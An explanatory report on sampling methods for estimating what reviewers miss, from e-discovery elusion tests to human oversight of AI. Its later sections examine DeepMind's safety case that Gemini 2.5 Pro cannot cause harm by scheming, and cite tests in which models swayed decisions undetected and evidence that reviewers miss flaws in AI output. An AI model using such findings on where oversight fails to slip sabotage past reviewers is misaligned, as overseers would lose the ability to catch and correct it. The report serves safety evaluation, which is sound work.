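Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. To estimate it, a lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. The customary sample has about 2,400 documents, which is enough to estimate any percentage to within two points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". Two percentage points is a wide margin when perhaps one document in 100 is relevant.

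Suppose the sample contains 2,000 documents and none is relevant. By the zero-failure bound, elusion is below about 0.15%. If the team discarded a million documents, it may still have missed up to about 1,500 relevant ones. How serious that is depends on how many relevant documents the team found.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents possibly missed | Share of all relevant documents |
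|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 60% |

If a review team has found 10,000 relevant documents, it would have to sample about 29,700 discarded documents and find none relevant to show that it missed fewer than 1% of all relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme example of a review that discards an entire collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is only 1%, although the review found nothing.

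e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) recommended elusion as an indirect way to estimate recall. Measuring recall directly to within five percentage points takes about 400 relevant documents, and if 1% of the collection is relevant, someone must read about 40,000 documents to find them. Sampling the discarded documents avoids this work only if a coarse answer is good enough. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that a small sample may contain no relevant documents and so give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

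A patent dispute in Illinois shows how little can be concluded from a low elusion rate. Deal Genius read a sample of 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. O2COOL then proposed a search that combined a product term with two people's names. It returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro, the special master appointed to settle disputes over the emails, later calculated in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* that the sample implied about 530 relevant documents among the 662,502 discarded. Given sampling error alone, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

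Favro thought the 28 documents raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test. But a properly drawn sample of 2,397 would miss all 28 about 89% of the time, so their absence from the sample is not evidence that Deal Genius drew the sample badly. The targeted search succeeded because the lawyers knew which names to look for. It could not show how many other relevant documents remained. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search.

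In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the court observed that parties and their lawyers may not want to know what a search missed, because the answer is sometimes bad. Researchers also leave discarded items unchecked. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared how well people and a language model selected studies for a literature review, and both had a recall of 82% to 83%. The study calls this figure "operational" because nobody had verified the discarded records. Any relevant studies among them are missing from the calculation.

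### The Broiler Chicken protocol

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they rejected. A US federal court had ordered a test of this kind in January 2018, in an antitrust case against chicken producers. The order, by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, required each party to test its review with a random sample of 3,000 documents:

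- 500 that the review had identified as relevant
- 500 that a human reviewer had read and rejected
- 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review.

A party that used no software had to draw 2,500 from the rejected documents instead.

A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 documents in a single mixed set, without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it. The order allowed this lawyer to have worked on the original review. The party multiplied the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of the group the sample came from. The sizes and results below are invented.

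| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as relevant | 12,500 | 500 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 40,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall = 10,000 / (10,000 + 2,000 + 1,000) = 77%.

A party that counted only the software's misses would report a recall of 92%, because the software passed 12,000 of the 13,000 relevant documents to the reviewers. In this example, the reviewers lost twice as many relevant documents as the software did. The estimate of the software's misses is much less certain because it depends on two documents, and its 95% interval runs from about 120 to 3,600. Even if the other two estimates were exact, overall recall could be from 64% to 82%.

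The order did not set a pass mark. It treated an estimate of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The other side received copies of the relevant documents that the test had uncovered, except privileged ones, and could judge whether they were important or merely repeated what it already had. The percentage alone would not show this, since a review can find 80% of the relevant documents and still miss the most important one.

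The protocol assumes that the collection was complete before the review began, so it does not count relevant documents that an earlier keyword filter removed. Maura Grossman, the court's special master in the case, adapted the protocol with Cormack in 2020, and they added a fourth sample of documents excluded by keywords.

### When the auditor misses the same documents

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognises every relevant document in the sample. Let e be the true elusion rate and s the fraction of the missed documents that the auditor would recognise as relevant. The chance that a randomly drawn document counts as a miss is then s × e, so if the auditor finds nothing in n documents,

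s × e < 3/n, and therefore e < 3/(s × n).

If an auditor samples 2,000 of a million discarded documents and finds no relevant ones, the audit can rule out more than about 1,500 misses with 95% confidence, provided the auditor recognises every relevant document. If the auditor recognises only a share s of them, the limit is higher. It is 3,000 when s is 50%. When s is 10%, there may be 15,000 misses, which would be 60% of all relevant documents if the team had found 10,000. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not raise s. If s is zero, the audit will find nothing even if the auditor reads every discarded document.

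The fraction s is hard to measure because it applies only to documents that the software or a reviewer has already missed. It equals one minus the auditor's conditional miss probability, and the auditor's general record may be a poor guide to that probability. A missed email may also never be discovered, unlike a missed cancer, which usually becomes apparent later.

The same formula applies to a hospital that audits a random sample of the drafts its pharmacist approved. If the auditor checks 2,000 approved drafts and finds no wrong dose, the joint failure probability is below about 0.15%. If the AI's error rate is 1%, q is then below about 15%. If the auditor notices only half of the errors that got past the pharmacist, the two bounds double to 0.3% and 30%.

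Hiding each document's history helps keep s high, because an auditor who knows a document was discarded may expect it to be irrelevant. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that if auditors know or can guess how others marked the documents, nobody can bound the resulting error.

Even a blind auditor applies only one person's idea of relevance. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers had accepted.

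The trial also shows that a human check can reduce recall. A generative AI tool working alone found 88% of the documents that the expert considered relevant (95% interval, 78% to 94%). When the junior lawyers had the final say on the tool's choices, recall fell to 59.5%. They had discarded nearly a third of the documents that the tool had found and the expert considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman do not treat every such disagreement as a mistake, because competent people often disagree about relevance. In an earlier study, one archivist judged the same documents at different times and his judgments were not fully consistent.

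Disagreement between experts limits what any test can show. According to Grossman and Cormack, two equally competent teams will agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that either one marks relevant. A careful reviewer measured against another expert would therefore appear to miss about 30%, and even a very large sample could not show that her miss rate is below 1%. They suggest giving the same sample to a second independent team and checking whether the original review agrees with the expert at least as well as that team does. This can show that a review is as good as ordinary expert work, but not that it misses almost nothing. A test can measure very low miss rates only for errors that competent judges agree on, such as a tenfold overdose.

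### Estimating misses from overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed items without examining the discarded ones. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two lawyers search the same collection separately. Anna finds 80 relevant documents and Ben finds 70, of which 56 are on both lists. Anna found 56 of Ben's 70, or 80%. If she also found 80% of all the relevant documents, there are 100 in total. Together they found 94, so both missed six. The general formula is

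missed by both = (found only by Anna × found only by Ben) / found by both,

which here is 24 × 14 / 56 = 6.

The estimate is valid only if Anna is equally likely to find a document whether or not Ben finds it. When some documents are harder for both of them, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula underestimates how many both miss and makes the process look safer than it is. The error can be large. In the pharmacy example at the start of this report, the AI and the pharmacist both catch about 907 of every 1,000 drug interactions, and each catches about 34 that the other misses. The formula estimates that both miss 1.3, but the true number is about 25.

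*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applied a related method to decide when lawyers can stop searching. One version stops when the best estimate of recall reaches the target, and a more cautious version uses the 95% confidence interval. Both worked well in simulations. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't cover relevant documents that the search cannot find.

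When reviewers tend to find the same items, a condition called positive dependence, the formula underestimates the number missed. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, therefore use its result as a lower bound. In their hypothetical example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of those.

| Who nominated the accepted papers | Accepted papers |
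|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 30 for each reviewer, 90 in total |
| Two reviewers only | 6 for each pair, 18 in total |
| All three reviewers | 12 |

Among the papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewers 1 and 2 each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 6 = 150, so under positive dependence all three reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers. Together they found 120 of at least 270, so their recall was at most 44%. Without the overlap data, recall could be anything from 13% to 100%.

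The bound of 150 requires positive dependence among the papers that reviewer 3 missed. This holds if every paper has a single level of difficulty, each reviewer is at least as likely to find an easier paper as a harder one, and their results are otherwise independent. Under the weaker assumption that reviewers 1 and 2 tend to find the same papers overall, the bound falls to 42 missed papers, because those two reviewers both missed at least 36 × 36 / 18 = 72 papers and reviewer 3 found 30 of them.

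The assumption of positive dependence can also be wrong. If one reviewer is good at finding theoretical papers and another at finding experimental ones, their lists will overlap very little even if they miss almost nothing between them. The formula would then greatly overestimate the number of misses. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound separately within each specialism. The calculation also ignores chance variation in the counts, although an overlap of only six could easily have been different. With an overlap of 13, the bound would be 69.

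The overlap between reviewers' findings gives a lower bound on misses but no upper bound. Papers that none of the reviewers can recognise don't affect the overlap, so even a very large overlap doesn't show that the reviewers found nearly everything.

### Another reviewer or a random audit

The conference in Chang and Zhang's example can get 200 more expert judgements. It could add a fourth AI reviewer and have experts judge the new nominations, or have experts read a random sample of the 800 papers that nobody nominated.

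If the fourth reviewer is interchangeable with the other three, it will add at most 30 acceptable papers. Each existing reviewer found 30 that the other two missed, and the fourth would have to find papers that three others missed, which can only be harder. If the bound of 150 is right, at least 120 acceptable papers would therefore remain undiscovered. A different kind of reviewer might find more, but we cannot predict how many from the existing results.

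An audit of 192 papers would estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If at least 150 were missed, the experts should expect to find 36 or more of them in the sample, which is more than the fourth reviewer could recover. The audit would also estimate how many remain. It requires no assumption about how the AI reviewers' errors are related, so it can show that assuming positive dependence was a mistake. If the experts found no acceptable paper among the 192, at most about ten could remain among the 800. But the audit uses nearly the whole budget, whereas a fourth reviewer might nominate only a few new papers for experts to judge.

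A sample of 192 is large enough here because the missed papers make up a large share of the discarded ones. With a million discarded documents, finding nothing in 192 would be consistent with as many as about 15,000 misses. An audit also depends on the experts' judgement. In the example, a paper is acceptable by definition if an expert would accept it, so s is 100%. In real use, an expert may overlook the same things as the AI reviewers.

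### Sampling by risk score

An audit can save effort by sampling more heavily from the discarded documents that the software scored as most likely to be relevant. Suppose a million discarded documents contain 1,000 relevant ones, of which 950 are among the 50,000 with the highest scores. An auditor could draw 1,000 documents from those 50,000 and another 1,000 from the other 950,000, estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and add the two estimates. The total estimated from these 2,000 documents would be as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 10,600.

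The estimate remains unbiased even if the scores are poor, provided that the auditor samples both parts at random and weights each result by the size of its part. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. Each relevant document found in the low-scoring sample represents 950 documents, so finding just one can double the estimated number of misses.

The result is misleading if the auditor samples only the high-scoring documents and assumes the others contain nothing relevant. The scores come from the software being audited, and its most confident mistakes have the lowest scores. If the low-scoring part held 2,000 relevant documents instead of 50, an auditor who sampled only the high-scoring part would still estimate about 950 misses, although the true number would be 2,950.

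Concentrating the sample on high-scoring documents also weakens the guarantee from a clean result. If none of the 1,000 low-scoring documents sampled is relevant, the low-scoring part could still contain about 2,840 misses. A simple random sample of 2,000 with no relevant documents would limit the misses in the whole million to about 1,500. An auditor who needs a guarantee that does not rely on the software's scores therefore has to take most of the sample from the low-scoring documents.

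## An AI developer's safety case that relied on human oversight

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), strong interest in safety cases for advanced AI began only in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case covered use inside the company, where a scheming model might sabotage code, research or decisions.

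According to the argument, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how the company has deployed it, to cause severe harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The first step depends on human oversight. Phuong and colleagues argued that companies' supervision of their employees has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, and that an AI under comparable supervision would need similar skill to get past it. The argument therefore assumes that the conditional miss probability q is very low for any AI with less than exceptional stealth. They inferred this from how rarely companies miss human saboteurs (a comparison miss rate, h) and gave no data for either rate.

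### What the external reviewers found

In April 2026, six external reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They concluded that the human-oversight baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind's diagram of the argument cites threat modelling and examples as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph drawing an intuitive analogy with employees.

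The case leaves out who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in and who can shut the model down. Unlike an employee, an AI can work faster than people can follow and produce more than they can read, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. Commercial pressure favours lighter checks, and people tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a system. If the AI also helps to write the monitoring software, oversight depends partly on the AI itself.

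One of DeepMind's own tests measured something close to a miss rate. Models tried to sway people's decisions and succeeded undetected 35% to 56% of the time. Swaying a decision is a different task from getting sabotaged code past a reviewer, so these figures don't estimate q for code review, but they give no reason to assume that q is small.

The external reviewers also cited accidents that ordinary oversight had failed to prevent, even though they involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

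DeepMind's premise was that people under ordinary oversight "cannot" cause severe harm, so a single counter-example, such as CrowdStrike's update, refutes it. Knight Capital's loss doesn't count as one because it was below the external reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Neither accident shows how often oversight fails, because that would require knowing how many faulty changes reviewers had stopped.

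DeepMind had listed several of these weaknesses in its paper, including that AI might receive weaker oversight than employees do. Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The external reviewers had no continuing exchange with DeepMind and described their work as a first response to the case. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They attributed the case's gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

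### What would have put a number on oversight

To claim a specific value for q, a developer needs to define a class of error, count how many of the AI's errors of that class reached reviewers and how many the reviewers missed, and get ground truth from a source other than those reviewers.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write code and defines the error class as changes that expose private data. Over a few months, 200 such changes reach human reviewers, who reject 194 and approve six. A separate team finds the six by checking every approved change. The estimate of q is 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 6.4%.

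Without the separate team's check, the company's records would show 194 catches and no misses. The zero-failure bound would put q below about 1.5%, half the rate at which the reviewers actually missed errors. If the company had counted all kinds of errors together, thousands of easily spotted formatting mistakes could have made the six misses a much smaller share of the total.

Errors that the AI corrects before anyone reviews its work do not belong in the count. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a project in which Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code. Errors occurred in 15 of 105 instances of code generation, or 14.3% (95% interval, 8.2% to 22.5%). Most were in the tests, and only four were in the code under test. All 15 were corrected before the code entered the project's permanent history. A developer who used 14.3% as p for the reviewers' workload would overestimate how many errors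 reach them, although the figure also omits any errors that nobody found.

The company in this example is measuring ordinary mistakes, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate sabotage. If a system chooses which errors to make, those errors are not a random sample, so the zero-failure bound is unjustified.

### People who check AI-written code and agents' work

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Much less is known about how well human evaluation works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies have used artificial tasks and indirect measures of success.

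*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 people as they wrote software with AI assistants. Only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One noticed at once that the AI's code let any user edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and it identified one. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

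If each session counts as one trial, the miss rate is 12 out of 14, or 86%, with a 95% interval from 57% to 98%. If a catch counts only when the participant found the flaw without the AI's help, the miss rate is 13 out of 14, with an interval from 66% to almost 100%. These intervals are very wide, but they rule out a small miss rate for people working this way. They are weaker evidence about professional code reviewers, because the participants were writing software and some never looked for security flaws.

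*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but did not produce the evidence needed to expose silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. Even if each of the 36 had faced one defect and caught it, the zero-failure bound on q would have been 8%.

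A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested how people check an agent that operates a computer. When people saw the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate. These results suggest that a safety case should not use reviewers' confidence as evidence of a low miss rate.

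An experiment with AI reviewers came much closer to the record a developer needs, because it had a defined error class, counts of errors and misses, and reliable ground truth. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a program that can prove mathematical statements to confirm that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. The model that had written each piece was then asked to check it for security flaws. The models missed 19 of the 89, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 31%. However, the experiment used only vulnerable code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly. It also didn't estimate how often human reviewers miss errors.

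Without such measurements, a joint failure rate might be estimated by multiplying separate error rates, but this is valid only if the errors are independent. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) considers a laboratory where a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives a joint failure probability of 20% × 30%, or 6%. Radpour uses this to argue that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory much safer, because machines do not get tired or distracted as people do.

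Given only the two miss rates, the probability that both the researcher and the AI miss a hazard could be anywhere from zero to 20%. In the London mammography trial, readers were four times as likely to miss a cancer that the AI had missed as one it had caught. If the same ratio held for the researcher, both would miss the same 12.6% of hazards. The AI would still help, since the researcher alone misses 20%, but the remaining risk would be about twice Radpour's estimate. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and calls for benchmarks that measure this.

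### How quickly shared errors show up

When errors are common, it takes little data to detect strong dependence. The clearest recent evidence is about AI judges (models that evaluate answers) and does not show how people behave.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong.

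If the nine models had erred independently, the expected number of items on which all nine were wrong would have been 0.04, but the observed number was 51. At the observed rate, a test of 58 items would have had a 95% chance of including at least one such failure, compared with about 0.2% under independence. A test of 58 items would therefore probably have been enough to reject independence, whereas detecting a doubling of very small miss rates takes tens of thousands of errors.

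Some of the overlap could arise because certain items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli simulated judges that erred independently within each of three levels of difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, but the real one was right only 72%. Shared difficulty explained only about 7% of this gap. Human disagreement would not reveal items that are easy for people but hard for AI models, so the models may share difficulties that the simulation left out. In addition, one-third of the items were chosen from those on which people disagreed most, where a "wrong" answer may be reasonable.

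The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula used for mammogram readers, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The best single model was almost exactly as accurate as the panel's majority.

More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were right 91% to 93% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller and less accurate models.

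For two judges that each err on 8% of cases, a correlation of ρ between their errors gives

q = 0.08 + ρ × 0.92 and h = 0.08 × (1 − ρ).

When ρ is 0.56, the second judge errs on about 60% of the cases that the first gets wrong and on 3.5% of the others. A developer who had one such model check another and used the checker's overall error rate of 8% as q would understate the joint failure probability by a factor of more than seven.

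Human reviewers may or may not share an AI's errors to this extent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an auditor's independence partly by what it shares with the audited AI, such as the underlying model, training data or software tools. A person shares none of these with an AI, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that people and AI may still find the same cases hard, which no list of shared components would show.

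A developer can test human reviewers for strong dependence with almost as small a sample as it would need for AI models. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of an AI's errors and 10% of comparable errors from another source. The sample-size formula used for the pharmacy gives about 11 errors of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, although an exact test would need somewhat more. If so small a test showed no difference, that would not justify using h in place of q.

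### Collecting errors before the next model arrives

AI developers replace their models within months, so they have little time to collect errors from any one version. DeepMind's case was meant to cover Gemini's immediate successors for four months. Reviewers would have to catch 2,995 errors in that time without missing one to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 0.1% of a model's errors.

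The table shows the work this would take over 120 days, assuming five minutes per output and 600 working hours per reviewer. The first two rows use error rates from *Between the Commits*, for all errors and for errors in the code alone. Both rates are probably too high for work that reaches a reviewer.

| AI error rate (p) | Outputs needed | Outputs per day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
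| 14.3% | 21,000 | 175 | 3 |
| 3.8% | 79,000 | 655 | 11 |
| 1% | 299,500 | 2,500 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 25,000 | 416 |
| 0.0001% | 3 billion | 25 million | 416,000 |

A large company could meet the requirements in the first three rows of the table, but it would also have to pay someone to establish the ground truth. All 2,995 errors must belong to the class of error that the claim covers. Errors serious enough to cause severe harm are presumably much rarer than ordinary coding mistakes, which puts them towards the bottom of the table. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most organisations cannot afford reliable test coverage even for an agent's ordinary behaviour, because agents take many steps and nobody can list every sequence in advance.

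The weaker claim that q is below 10% is much more practical to show. With p at 1%, it requires reviewing about 24 outputs a day for four months, which takes less than half of one reviewer's working time. Even with p at 0.1%, four full-time reviewers could do it.

Once a new model arrives, the earlier record counts only as far as the developer can show that reviewers do no worse on the new model's errors, as with self-driving cars in a new city. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case added that it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve. Better planning and a better understanding of its situation make a model more useful, but may also make it better at avoiding oversight. Developers also update models between major releases, so the evidence may go out of date before the four months are over.

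Developers can sometimes estimate how often a model will do something rare without waiting for many examples. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate the frequency of rare model behaviour from smaller tests. Such methods can help estimate p but not q, because they don't involve showing the model's errors to a reviewer. If extrapolation suggests that a model fails once in a million outputs, the developer still has no evidence on whether a person would notice the failure.

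### How to record the claim

A claim about reviewers in a safety case needs a stated confidence as well as a limit on q, just as a zero-failure bound does. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how developers could work out that confidence.

Barrett and colleagues used a framework called Assurance 2.0, as the 2026 external review later did. It requires an argument that connects each piece of evidence to the claim it supports, and it treats every unresolved doubt as a possible reason to reject the case. For the company with the coding agent, an entry on human review might look like this:

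| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | People reviewing code from this version of the model miss fewer than 10% of changes that expose private data |
| Evidence | 48 such changes reached reviewers in normal work, and they rejected all 48 |
| Ground truth | A separate team checked every approved change |
| Argument | The 48 changes came from the same teams and tasks that will use the model |
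| Remaining doubts | The separate team may overlook the same flaws, and a reviewer's workload may rise |
| Expiry | The claim lapses when the model, the tools or the review process changes |

The example uses 48 changes instead of the 29 needed for 95% confidence because the claim is only one part of a larger argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cybersecurity safety case, and the fragment had seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. At 99.3% confidence, showing that q is at most 10% takes 48 catches without a miss, and showing that it is at most 0.1% takes 4,960 instead of 2,995.

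This calculation shows only roughly how much evidence is required. Barrett and colleagues define confidence as a degree of belief, which cannot be derived from a zero-failure bound without a prior. They also caution that their result applies to arguments whose parts are independent and must all hold. If a developer can support one claim with several different lines of evidence, each line may need less confidence.

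They proposed having language models act as experts who estimate the confidence in each part of the argument. Other people could repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But Kohli's nine models often gave the same wrong answer, so agreement among such models should add less confidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers tend to test a finished model, find no serious problem and call it safe. Aircraft manufacturers also run tests, but their safety cases rest on engineering decisions made throughout development, and they keep those cases up to date until the aircraft is retired. A developer applying this approach to human review would, before the model is in use, set limits on reviewers' workload and decide who can block a release. It would then keep recording misses for as long as the model stays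 in service.

### When a grade is better than a number

The external reviewers of DeepMind's case tried to calculate how strongly its tests supported its claims, but chose not to publish point estimates because the calculation needed highly subjective probabilities and the tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file, and the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests in total. The main disagreement was over whether failing these tests shows that a model would also fail in real use, and a more precise calculation could not settle that.

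They used five grades instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak confirmation that this was true in real use. A single percentage could have hidden that difference and would have looked more precise than the evidence justified.

The same external reviewers nevertheless asked developers to set numerical risk targets and quantify the remaining risk. These two positions are compatible if developers count what they can and grade the rest. A company can count how many of its AI's coding errors reach human reviewers and how many they miss. It has no comparable count for whether a stealth test predicts behaviour in real use, so a grade with written reasons is more honest than a number.

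DeepMind's premise about oversight covered both ordinary errors and deliberate sabotage. It is possible to count how often reviewers miss ordinary errors in AI-written code, and a few dozen errors would have been enough to test a modest claim. How often they would miss deliberate sabotage is much harder to estimate, and a qualitative argument may be the only option. That argument can cover, for example, whether reviewers have enough time, whether they can reverse a change after approving it, and whether a second safeguard works differently.

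However, a grade cannot replace q in a calculation. If an AI errs on 1% of its outputs and the safety case rates support for human review as moderate without estimating q, the probability that the AI errs and the reviewer misses it could be anywhere from zero to 1%.
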